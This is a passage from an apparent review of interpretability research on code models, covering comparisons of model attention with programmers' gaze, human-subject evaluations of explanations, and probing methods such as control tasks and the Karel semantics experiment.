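Ranks don't show how much attention each token gets. People could spend 90% of their time on `>` while the model spreads its attention almost evenly, and the rank correlation could still be 0.8. A fairly high correlation can also come from a simple shared preference. Suppose a function has 20 names and 20 punctuation marks, and people rank every name above every punctuation mark. A rule that also put names first, but ordered the tokens within each group at random, would have an average correlation of 0.75 with people. Real human rankings don't separate the two groups this cleanly, but a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 could still reflect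 little more than a preference for names over punctuation.

### Different scores for the same model

In the 2021 study, Pradel and Paltenghi asked 91 participants to name Java methods after reading the methods' blurred bodies. They collected 1,508 attention maps for 250 methods, about six per method. They compared these maps with the attention of two models that did the same task, a convolutional network from 2016 and a transformer from 2020.

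Both models have two kinds of attention. Ordinary attention controls how much each part of the code contributes to the vector from which the model predicts the next word of the name. Copy attention lets the model take a word directly from the code. In simplified form, the probability of the next word $w$ is

$$P(w) = \lambda \sum_{i:\,x_i = w} \kappa_i \;+\; (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the copy weight on token $x_i$, $\lambda$ is how much the model relies on copying, and $P_{\text{vocab}}$ is its prediction from a fixed vocabulary. One of the methods in the study is called `updateState`. The word "update" appears nowhere in its body and has to come from the vocabulary, but `state` appears many times. *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code* (2016), which introduced the convolutional model, gives an example from another method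 in which $\lambda$ was 0.97 during copying. With that value and a total copy weight of 0.8 on the occurrences of `state`, copying alone would give "state" a probability of 0.776.

The table shows the correlations with people. A method counts as named well if the F1 score for the words of its name is at least 0.5. Predicting `getState` for `updateState` would just qualify, because one of the two words is right.

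| Model and kind of attention | All methods | Methods named well |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, ordinary | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Whether each model resembles people therefore depends on which of its weights are used. Pradel and Paltenghi see the copy results as support for the intuition behind copy attention. That seems fair, but the task makes agreement between people and copy attention likely. People trying to name a method look for words that belong in the name, and copy attention learns to point to those words. A similar result might not hold for a task whose answer isn't already written in the code.

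They conclude from the last column that more human-like predictions are more accurate. But that column compares easier methods with all methods. If the words of a method's name are prominent in its body, people will look at them and the model will tend to predict the name correctly, so agreement and accuracy would rise together even if neither affected the other. The paper also recommends building models that imitate people more closely, and some researchers have since trained models on gaze data, as in *EyeTrans* (2024).

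People looked at string literals, which the models mostly ignored, while the transformer put weight on syntax that people passed over. Pradel and Paltenghi describe this as attention the model "wastes" on understanding syntax, but it may be useful. A person can see from the indentation where a block ends, while a model that reads a sequence of tokens may need the brackets to find the same boundary. When Troshin and Chirkova hid punctuation from their models, their probes did worse on almost every task.

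### Two repair models with opposite strategies

Huber and colleagues gave 27 developers four small Java programs each, drawn from a set of 16 with single-line bugs. They excluded ten sessions in which people admitted using outside help, which left 98. The editor highlighted the faulty line and allowed changes only there. The two models, SequenceR and Recoder, both published in 2021, also received the location of the bug. SequenceR is a recurrent network that reads code as a sequence of tokens, and Recoder is a transformer that reads the syntax tree.

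| | Mean correlation with developers | Attention on the faulty line | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.56 | 36.8% | 16 of 16 |
| Recoder | 0.44 | 12.7% | 5 of 16 |
| SequenceR | 0.35 | 67.1% | 6 of 16 |

A bug counts as fixed if at least one attempt was correct. The developers together made five to seven attempts per bug, while the models made up to 100. Of the individual attempts, 67.3% of the developers' were correct, compared with under 3% of the models'.

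The correlations are probably too high, because Huber and colleagues discarded every pair of maps whose correlation was not statistically significant. For a program of 100 tokens, this removes correlations between roughly −0.2 and 0.2. The correlation among developers has the same problem, so the ranking of the three figures is more trustworthy than their values.

Even if the figures are accurate, they show little about how the models work. SequenceR put two-thirds of its attention on the faulty line and Recoder put only one-eighth there, yet both models' attention correlated positively with that of developers, whose share was in between. The correlation between the two models was only 0.27. Huber and colleagues suggest that closer agreement with developers may indicate a better repair model, because Recoder agrees more and had beaten SequenceR in earlier work. But this compares only two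 models, and in their own experiment SequenceR fixed one more bug than Recoder.

They also found that developers gave operators more than an even share of attention while the models did not, and they call this a possible blind spot. One example is a square-root program that neither model repaired, which subtracts `approx` where it should subtract `approx * approx`. But both models fixed the two bugs, out of 16, that consisted of a wrong comparison operator, so low attention to operators didn't prevent them from replacing one in those cases.

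### How follow-up attention combines weights across tokens

In a study first released in 2022 and published in 2024, Paltenghi and colleagues tested larger models on longer programs. In 92 eye-tracking sessions, 25 developers answered questions such as what would happen if someone removed a particular function call. The researchers gave the same questions to CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, which have 6 to 16 billion parameters.

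For each pair of tokens, they took the largest attention weight across all layers and heads, then scored each token by the average weight it received from later tokens. These scores correlated with developers' attention at about 0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J, which had trained mainly on ordinary text. Despite its low correlation, GPT-J answered nearly as well as the other two models, with 36.3% of its answers at least partly correct, compared with 39.3% for CodeGen, 37.7% for InCoder and almost 70% for developers. The pattern from the 2021 study held only for InCoder, whose agreement with developers was significantly higher when both the person and the model were right than when both were wrong.

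Their main proposal, follow-up attention, concerns movement between tokens. When a person looks at `limit` on line 4 and then at the parameter list on line 1, the jump suggests a connection between the two. The equivalent in a model, they propose, is that the tokens drawing on one token in one layer draw on another in the next. Let $f_i^{(z)}$ be the list of weights that later tokens give to token $i$ at layer $z$, added up over the heads. The strength of the connection from $i$ to $j$ is

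$$S_{ij} = \sum_{z=1}^{L-1} \frac{f_i^{(z)} \cdot f_j^{(z+1)}}{\lVert f_i^{(z)} \rVert\, \lVert f_j^{(z+1)} \rVert}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and the lists cover only tokens that come after both $i$ and $j$. Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when no token draws on both. Suppose three later tokens give token $i$ weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 at layer 5. If they give token $j$ weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 at layer 6, that layer pair adds 0.98 to the connection. If they give $j$ weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.1 instead, it adds only 0.20.

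For developers, a jump from one part of the code to another counts for more if the second look follows soon after the first and lasts longer. Paltenghi and colleagues also adjusted for distance, because people mostly look near where they are already looking, and added up the scores for each line. They then used a given starting point to examine which lines developers look at next. Follow-up attention had a correlation of 0.49 with developers, compared with 0.56 between developers.

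In their summary, they also report that the method predicts the next line with 47% accuracy, but this figure is the overlap between the three lines the method ranks highest and the three with the strongest connections in the developer's session. Another developer's session gave an overlap of 42.3%, so follow-up attention was slightly better than a second person at picking the top three lines, though slightly worse at ranking all of them. A single session is a noisy predictor because it includes one person's habits and detours.

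The overlap was already substantial when they used only the first layers of CodeGen. They suggest that the method may need very little processing by the model, and perhaps only the initial token vectors. This would be fine for a tool that recommends where to look next, but it gives less support to the claim that a model reasons like a programmer, since the first layers do very little of the computation that leads to an answer.

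### Training attention to match gaze

Recent work suggests that gaze over code is partly predictable, but that programmers agree less on where to look than proponents of these comparisons assume. In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, Su and McMillan (2026) used three existing eye-tracking datasets to further train a language model of about 350 million parameters, so that some of its attention weights would match the share of time people spent looking at each word. The table gives Pearson correlations, which compare the amounts of attention and not just the ranks. The earlier model in the table is the one Bansal and colleagues designed to predict gaze from the syntax tree.

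| Task in the dataset | People with each other | Earlier model | Su and McMillan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing Java methods, with access to the whole project | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Describing Java methods one at a time | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Finding memory bugs in C | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

People agreed only weakly when searching for bugs. In the first dataset, an individual's correlation with the rest of the group ranged from 0.08 to 0.57, depending on the person and the method. The Spearman correlations between people were 0.29 to 0.46, lower than the 0.56 in the repair study. Part of the difference may arise because Su and McMillan compared only words that people had looked at, which excludes agreement about tokens that everyone ignores. Still, if skilled programmers differ this much about where to look, a model whose attention differs from theirs isn't necessarily flawed.

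On two of the datasets, the model matched the group better than individuals matched one another. Su and McMillan say this doesn't make it "more human" than people, because it learned an average over many readers and each reader has their own habits. The agreement came from training, so it doesn't show that language models naturally attend as programmers do. In one example, a version trained without the correlation part of the objective gave a lot of attention to the name `compareTo` in a method call, where people had spent little time. People looked more at `fco2`, one of the inputs to the call, and the full version correctly predicted their attention to both.

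In a second experiment, they asked models to predict the order in which programmers would look at words. They measured the error by edit distance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst score. When people were reading code, their model scored 0.87, while GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 0.96. All three scores are poor, and GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small models from 2025 with no special training for the task. For those two models, the test also measures only how well they predict the order in which people look at words, not which tokens they use themselves.

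### Whether attention weights explain anything

All of this would matter much less for interpretability if attention weights had little to do with why a model gives its answers. Paltenghi and colleagues summarise the dispute over this, which began with models of ordinary language. Critics, beginning with Jain and Wallace in 2019, observed that attention weights in recurrent networks often disagree with other measures of which words matter, and that very different weights can be constructed that produce the same prediction.

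The second observation can be seen in how attention mixes the vectors $v_j$ in proportion to the weights. Suppose the two occurrences of `total` on lines 2 and 5 have almost the same $v_j$. Weights of 0.6 and 0.1 then give nearly the same mixture as weights of 0.1 and 0.6, so the rest of the model receives nearly the same input. One set of weights might match where programmers attend and the other might not, even though the model would behave the same way with either.

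Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the critics had built their alternative weights separately for each prediction. A trained model that consistently produced misleading weights would be much harder to find. On this view, the weights are one plausible explanation of a prediction, even if not the only one. Paltenghi and colleagues add two points in favour of attention. First, some changes to a model's design or training make the weights harder to manipulate, and one of these, a connection that carries each token's vector past the attention step, is standard in transformers. Second, Rabin and colleagues found that the tokens left after program reduction largely overlapped with those that received the most attention.

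The reply rebuts the charge that attention weights are arbitrary well, but it doesn't show that the weights measure how much each token contributed, which a comparison with programmers requires. The overlap with program reduction is more relevant because reduction tests the model's output. However, this overlap shows only that the highly weighted tokens are often sufficient for a prediction.

Attention is harder to interpret in transformers because, after the first layer, the vector at `limit` also contains information from other tokens, so a weight on that position is not just a weight on the word. Huber and colleagues used Recoder's first layer for this reason, but that layer is also the furthest from the output. Su and McMillan used the last layer because earlier research had found it to be the most like human attention. That choice is sensible for predicting gaze, but it would bias a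 score of how closely a model resembles people, because the layer was chosen for its resemblance. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) concludes from the earlier comparisons that the result depends heavily on the task and on how researchers measure the model's focus. Su and McMillan explicitly take no position on whether attention is explanation.

The critics' objection is much weaker for copy attention. In the naming models, the copy weight on a word goes directly into the probability of writing that word, so moving the weight from `state` to a different word would change the prediction. Copy weights also agreed best with programmers. But they explain only where the word came from. The attention map doesn't include the computation that produced the weights, so it can't explain why the model preferred `state` to some other name in the method.

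## Scoring an explanation by what programmers can do with it

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being interpretable. A complete printout of the calculations behind a model's output would be perfectly faithful, but no programmer could use it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human or present it in terms they can understand. On that definition, the only direct way to test an explanation is to give it to people and see what they can do with it.

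In the studies of programmers' attention, participants revealed where they looked but never received an explanation of a model's output, so these studies don't measure what programmers can do with one.

Researchers also can't safely assume they know what programmers will understand. Khati and colleagues argue that developers reason in categories such as conditionals and loops, so explanations should use those categories instead of single tokens. That seems right, but only a study of developers can test it.

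### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

| Level | What it requires | Example for a vulnerability detector |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People doing the real task | Developers review code with or without the detector's explanations, and researchers count the flaws they miss |
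| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | People use an explanation to predict the detector's answer |
| Functionally grounded | A formal score and no people | Researchers delete the highlighted code and measure the fall in the detector's confidence |

Most of the scores described so far are functionally grounded. A researcher can calculate selectivity, sufficiency, the stability of Robin's selections and the correlation between attention maps without anyone reading an explanation. Paulo and Belrose, however, did a simplified, human-grounded task when they picked out the passage that didn't activate a feature. Preference studies, such as Kou and colleagues' on code models, are also human-grounded. Cito and colleagues came closer to a real task when they asked engineers whether a model's predictions about code changes were right.

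Doshi-Velez and Kim consider scores computed without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model or explanation. This validation is largely missing for code models. None of the experiments described so far showed that explanations that score better on a measure such as comprehensiveness help programmers more.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small. The results also depend on how the explanation is displayed and how skilled the participants are. For example, a good explanation may fail because the diagram is unreadable, and a bad explanation may not hurt the performance of an expert who ignores it. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanations being tested with ones written by people, which would give some idea of how much help to expect from any explanation.

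### How to test whether programmers can predict a code model

Simulatability tests avoid asking anyone's opinion. Participants predict what the model will do, and the correct answer is whatever the model actually does.

For a vulnerability detector, the researcher might choose 60 C functions and record the detector's answer for each. *ConSim* (2025) divides the rest of the procedure into three phases. Participants first read a description of the task. They then study some of the functions, say 20, together with the detector's answers. One of two groups also sees an explanation of each answer, such as highlighted lines. Finally, everyone predicts the detector's answers for the remaining 40 functions, and the researcher calculates the normalised gain from the two groups' accuracy.

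Participants have to predict the detector's answer even when they think it is wrong, so the choice of functions matters. If the detector classifies 90% of them correctly, a skilled programmer can ignore the explanations, look for vulnerabilities herself and score 90%, which leaves at most 10 percentage points for the explanations to add. If the researcher instead chooses functions so that the detector classifies half of them incorrectly, knowing the right answer doesn't help predict the detector's answer.

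In the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, participants see an explanation of the output they are predicting. An explanation such as "the copy on line 7 can overflow the buffer" reveals that the detector's answer is yes, but not much about how the detector works. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) adjusts the score for explanations that leak the output. *ALMANACS* (2023) withholds explanations of the test inputs, as in the procedure above, so the observer must generalise from earlier examples.

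A researcher can also show participants a function, the detector's answer and an explanation, then ask them to predict the detector's answer for an edited version of the function. Participants can also reply that they can't tell from the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores explanations in this kind of test on generality and precision. "It flags every call to `strcpy`" is very general, because it implies an answer for any function with such a call, but it is precise only if the detector does flag them all. "It flagged the call on line 7" supports hardly any predictions about other code.

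Nobody can predict 40 tokens of a code generator's output exactly, so studies of code generators need to ask participants a different question. They could ask whether the generated code will pass its tests, which is also what a developer most needs to know.

A brief literature search found no study that compared programmers' predictions of a code model's outputs or errors with and without explanations, though a wider search might find one. The closest is Cito and colleagues' study, which had only three participants.

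Outside code, researchers often use language models in place of people. *ALMANACS* calls human evaluation the gold standard, but expensive and slow. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used this way can bypass the explanations. The risk seems especially serious for code, because a language model may be able to do the task itself, or may make the same mistakes as the model it is predicting. Its success would then show little about whether a programmer could use the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has a better design because it tested both people and language models, but it did not test them on code.

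### What programmers said about grouped explanations

Surveys of code explanations have mostly asked people what they think of the explanations. Two tested displays that group tokens into units of syntax.

Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*, introduced ASTxplainer, which measures a model's confidence in each node of the syntax tree by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the node's tokens. It colours high-confidence nodes blue and low-confidence nodes red, but doesn't show why the model's confidence was high or low. The colouring also depends on which average the researcher chooses. In one example, the five parts of a parameter list, `(string, character)`, had probabilities of 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which have a mean of 0.23 and a median of 0.1.

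The survey drew 40 responses. Participants saw four Python completions, some with syntax errors. They were split into a control group and three groups that each saw one kind of display. The partial tree leaves out the individual tokens. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed with each description.

| Display | Useful | Readable | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in sequence | 57% | 29% | 43% |
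| Partial syntax tree | 43% | 57% | 14% |
| Full syntax tree | 50% | 17% | 67% |

More people found the plain sequence of tokens useful than either tree, which is the opposite of what you would expect if grouping tokens helped. But the percentages fit groups of only seven, seven and six people, so the gap between 57% and 43% would be one person. The partial tree may be easier to read, but the survey can't establish which display is more useful. In their summary, Palacio and colleagues report that 29% found the partial tree useful, but that figure leaves out the people who strongly agreed.

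Khati and colleagues' method, CodeQ, groups the input tokens that explain a model's predictions instead of the model's confidence in them. It starts from the small sets of input tokens, described earlier, that are sufficient to produce each predicted token. For one prediction of `else`, the set included `if`, `self`, `context`, `=` and a line break. CodeQ replaces each token with a category, so that `if` counts as a conditional, and combines the results over thousands of predictions. Khati and colleagues support their categories by reporting that grouping roughly halves the entropy of the explanations, a measure of how unpredictable they are. But sorting many tokens into a few categories would lower the entropy under almost any scheme, including one that made no sense to programmers.

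CodeQ was also evaluated in a survey of 37 people, 22 of them students and 15 researchers. The participants saw five Python completions and five generated Java tests, and eight of the ten outputs were wrong. For code completion, 78% found the syntax-based explanations informative and none disagreed, but only 52% found the diagrams easy to read. While 89% thought CodeQ could be useful for fine-tuning a model, 56% thought it could be useful for debugging one and 22% disagreed.

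Only 53.6% agreed with the model's reasons for its completions, and 62% with its reasons for the tests. Khati and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model reasons differently from people. But low agreement need not count against the explanations. When an output is wrong, a good explanation may well show reasons that a programmer would reject, and seeing those reasons could be what makes the explanation informative.

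The larger problem is that participants saw no other kind of explanation, so the 78% might reflect the appeal of any reasonable diagram. Participants also judged whether each output was correct before they saw the explanations. If Khati and colleagues had asked again afterwards, they could have measured whether the explanations helped people notice errors. They acknowledge that they ran no task-based evaluation, and they advise caution about claims that CodeQ would help in real work.

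### Why readers cannot rate faithfulness

Vitale and colleagues surveyed people about the usefulness of FeatureSHAP's explanations as well as their faithfulness. About half of the participants were PhD students and 19% worked in industry. Each participant saw six examples, three of generated code and three of summaries, with parts of the input highlighted according to their contribution to the output, as estimated by FeatureSHAP. The median ratings for both qualities were 4 out of 5 on each task, although the median for faithfulness was 3 on one code generation example.

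The faithfulness question was whether the "most intensely highlighted parts are also the most important ones behind the model's summary". Participants saw the input, the output and the highlighting, but not how the output changed when parts of the input were missing, which is the evidence FeatureSHAP uses to assign credit. In one example, the line `operation_name = response["name"]` received 0% of the credit. A programmer can say whether that line matters to a summary of the function, but would have to run the model without the line to find out whether it affected the model's summary.

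So participants could only compare the highlighting with what they would have considered important themselves. Vitale and colleagues describe the question similarly, as whether the highlighting matched people's "own judgment of importance". This comparison measures plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg argued is all that people can judge.

Showing some participants shuffled highlighting would reveal whether they were paying attention to what it marked. But if they rated the shuffled version much lower, this would show only that people can tell sensible highlighting from random highlighting, not that the model used the code that was sensibly highlighted.

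Some of the usefulness questions have a different weakness, because they require people to predict their own behaviour. One question was whether the highlighting would help them accept, modify or reject the output. Some participants thought it would help them check that the model had covered every requirement, and one planned to use it to write a better prompt. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the rest. Any of them could be right, and ratings can't show which effect is more common.

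### Trust and decisions in code review

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, recorded what people said and what they did. They recruited online 34 people with programming experience and showed each of them nine real changes to a Python project. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. For three of the changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw written review comments. For the remaining three, they saw the recommendation and comments, and could hover over highlighted code to read how it supported the comments.

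| What participants saw | Stated trust, out of 5 | Decisions that followed the AI | Mean time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 of 102 (66.7%) | 164 seconds |
| With comments | 3.77 | 91 of 102 (89.2%) | 148 seconds |
| With comments and inline explanations | 3.99 | 79 of 102 (77.5%) | 166 seconds |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences were significant. People reported more trust with the fullest explanations than with no explanation, and they agreed with the AI more with comments alone than with no explanation. They reported the most trust with the fullest explanations, yet rejected the AI's advice about twice as often as they did with comments alone. However, these two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly in trust or agreement, and the differences in time were not significant either.

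Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to object to. Participants' reasons for their decisions offer some support, since every response that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning or disagreement with it came from the condition with inline explanations. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation to reject the change, and so accepted the change.

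An explanation should make that kind of scrutiny possible, but here the scrutiny led to a decision the study counted as wrong. All nine of the AI's recommendations matched the real project's decisions on the changes, so any disagreement with the AI counted as an error. Participants made 23 errors with the fullest explanations, 11 with comments alone and 34 with neither. Someone who always followed the AI would have made none. The experiment therefore can't distinguish careful reading from confusion, or justified trust from blind trust. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a study that includes flawed recommendations.

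Because of a shuffling error, some changes also appeared more often in one condition than in another. With only nine changes, a few unusually easy or hard ones could have affected the comparison. GPT-4o wrote the explanations when asked to elaborate on its own feedback, and Gao and colleagues accept that these may be rationalisations. The experiment measures how people respond to such text, whether or not it describes the model faithfully.

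### Highlighting the tokens that need attention

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on code that contained errors. Thirty programmers corrected completions that OpenAI's Codex model had written in 2022 for short Python problems. The completions had no highlighting, highlighting on the tokens the model had given the lowest probability, or highlighting on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit.

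A model can give correct code a low probability and a mistake a high one. If `total`, `count`, `result` and `n` are equally good names for the counter in `count_above`, the model might give each a probability of about 0.25. The same model might wrongly write `<` instead of `>` with a probability of 0.9. In an example from the study, highlighting by probability marked a function's name, which wasn't necessarily wrong, while highlighting by likely edits marked a `1` that should have been `-1`.

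The researchers estimated how likely a token was to be edited by having nine other programmers correct the same completions, six per problem. If three of the six changed a token, its score was 0.5.

Highlighting likely edits helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes, and they rated it as more useful. Highlighting by probability was no better than no highlighting on several measures. This casts some doubt on the ratings for ASTxplainer, which displays the same probabilities, since people may find a display of the model's confidence useful without working any better with it. However, the two studies used different displays and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

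The result also shows that an aid can be useful without explaining the model. The highlighting by probability was faithful in that it showed the model's own numbers. The highlighting that helped was based entirely on other programmers' corrections and contained no information about how the model had produced the code. That highlighting is close to the human-made baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend. So better performance on a task is good evidence that an explanation is useful, but it isn't enough to show that people understand the model.

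The benefit is probably larger than a real tool could provide, because the edit scores were almost an answer key for these completions. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general version could learn from large records of programmers' edits, but its predictions for new code would be less accurate. They also made sure that every completion contained an error, so the study can't show whether highlighting would lead people to change correct code.

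When participants saw alternative designs, they strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities. They also asked to be told why a token was uncertain, to help them diagnose the bug. Neither kind of highlighting could explain this, because one showed only a token's probability and the other showed only how often people had changed it.

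## Whether information that can be read out is information the model uses

Unlike highlighting based on programmers' edits, a probe reads the model's own hidden states, but researchers disagree about what its accuracy shows.

Critics of probing raise two objections to its defenders' argument that a small classifier can't find structure that isn't there. The first, which Hewitt and Liang raised in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is that the probe may have learned the task itself. The second is that the information may be present without affecting the output. For example, a model might track how deeply each line is nested because this helps it indent code, but write the same summaries without that information.

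### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their real task was to label English words with 45 parts of speech. For the control, they drew a random label for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. In code, `limit` might get label 7 and `return` label 3 wherever they appear. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

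| | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Probe B | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Probe A is more accurate, but it is also much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states. A probe that can memorise may not have done so on the real task, so the subtraction doesn't split the 0.90 into a memorised part and a genuine part.

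Probes with similar accuracy can differ widely in selectivity. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a small neural network labelled parts of speech with 97.2% and 97.3% accuracy. On random labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, which gives selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 points. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. This could explain some of the disagreement about which layers of code models encode syntax.

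Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that because a word keeps the same random label everywhere, the best possible solution is pure memorisation. Real labels depend on context, as when `limit` is a parameter on line 1 and part of a comparison on line 4. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look the least selective, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Hidden states that clearly identify each word would also make those labels easy to learn.

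High selectivity does not by itself show that hidden states genuinely encode a property, because random labels test for only one shortcut. The type probes of Gorgone and Carcassi were highly selective for an argument's type even where a visible number revealed the type. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, nevertheless takes high selectivity to indicate genuine encoding.

A better control tests for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states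 at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still beat those trained on shuffled labels, by 0.284 and 0.263 AUC on average for the two models. The same design would suit the study of coding agents by Silva and colleagues, with labels shuffled only among program versions with the same number of edits.

### Probing without a trained classifier

Another option is to avoid training a classifier. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, applied a method called DirectProbe to models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. For each pair of tokens, they joined or subtracted the two hidden states and labelled the result, for example by whether data flows between the tokens. DirectProbe sorts these points into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label, and gives a new pair the label of the nearest cluster. If there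 is only one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate the labels, so a linear probe is adequate. Extra clusters mean the information is arranged in a more complicated way.

Anand and colleagues usually found more clusters than labels and concluded that linear probes aren't enough for code models, but their results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. When the task was to predict how far a keyword is from an identifier in the syntax tree, four of the eight models needed exactly five clusters for five labels.

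That task also gave the worst results. The distance depends on the form of the statement. In the paper's trees, `if` is two edges from the variable in `if ready:` and three edges from `item` in `if item == limit:`. With GraphCodeBERT, accuracy was 79% for pairs two edges apart and 49–68% for pairs further apart. Existing data-flow links could be read from the same model's hidden states 93–94% of the time, although the model also receives data flow as an input.

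They also questioned how earlier studies, including Wan and colleagues', compared attention with the syntax tree. Those studies treated two tokens as linked only if the attention weight between them exceeded 0.3, which excludes more than 99.5% of the weights. The remaining links mostly match real relations in the tree but cover few of them. The attention heads with the highest precision often just attend to the next token, which is nearly always related to the current one. A threshold of 0.05 gave the best balance of precision and recall. Even at that threshold, the best heads captured only 30–40% of syntactic relations and about half of data-flow relations, and links between keywords and identifiers were mostly missing.

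From this, Anand and colleagues argue that code models don't understand how to evaluate the expression in a condition, and that transformers may be fundamentally limited in this respect. Their evidence doesn't establish either claim. Information can pass from one token to another through a third over two layers, without any attention head linking the two directly. DirectProbe still learns from labelled examples, so low accuracy shows only that this way of reading the states failed. Anand and colleagues also found less readable structure in larger and fine-tuned models, which perform better on benchmarks, and they attribute the better performance to memorised code and shortcuts. But these models could equally hold the information in a form the method misses, or not need it.

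Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, found a case where the model that lost readable information about syntax also performed worse. They used DirectProbe to compare CodeSSM, a state space model, with RoCoder, a transformer of similar size trained on the same amount of data. State space models pass information along a sequence through learned filters instead of attention. After general training, CodeSSM's hidden states revealed more about syntax than RoCoder's. During further training on type inference, CodeSSM lost some of this information, particularly about nearby tokens, while RoCoder gained some. CodeSSM is also worse than RoCoder at type inference.

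They traced the loss to a change in the filters of CodeSSM's early layers and redesigned the architecture to prevent it. The new versions gained up to 6 points on a code search benchmark and 2 points on type inference, the task that had prompted the diagnosis. The analysis was therefore useful for designing a model, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the syntactic relations, because a new architecture changes much more than the information in the hidden states.

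### The same commands with different meanings

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tries to separate what a model represents from what a probe has learned. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training example contained five grids, each shown before and after the program ran, followed by the program itself. The model never received the grids in between. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

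As the model wrote each command, probes used its hidden states to predict the robot's position and direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. Averaged over these three properties, a linear probe scored 63.2% and the strongest neural network probe scored 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores rose closely with the model's success at writing programs, though many things improve together during training.

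The hidden states might hold only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to execute the list. If so, a new probe should learn to execute the same list under different rules just as well. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, recalculated where the robot would be, and trained new probes on the original hidden states. One set of rules swaps left and right. The other, which they call adversarial, gives every command a new effect.

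Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `turnRight`, `move`. Under the real rules, it ends one square east, facing east. With left and right swapped, it ends one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial rules, `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left, so it ends one square north, facing west.

| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
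| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Network with two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the altered rules, so the hidden states seem to contain more than a neutral list of commands, but it is hard to say how much more. Under the real rules, the two marker commands leave the robot where it is, but under the adversarial rules every command either turns it or tries to move it. This probably makes its position and direction harder to predict, whatever the hidden states contain. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the drop from doing so was only 1.7 points with the strongest probe. Jin and Rinard expected this drop to be small, since a probe could recover most of the swapped path by mirroring the real one. The prompt also includes the grids after the program has run, and information about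 those would mainly help under the real rules.

They also report that the hidden states contain information about commands the model hasn't written yet. Two steps ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that assumes the robot's state stays the same. One step ahead, the probe scored 79.2% and the baseline 83.9%. The baseline is hard to beat because it uses the robot's true current state, but these results are still weak evidence of planning.

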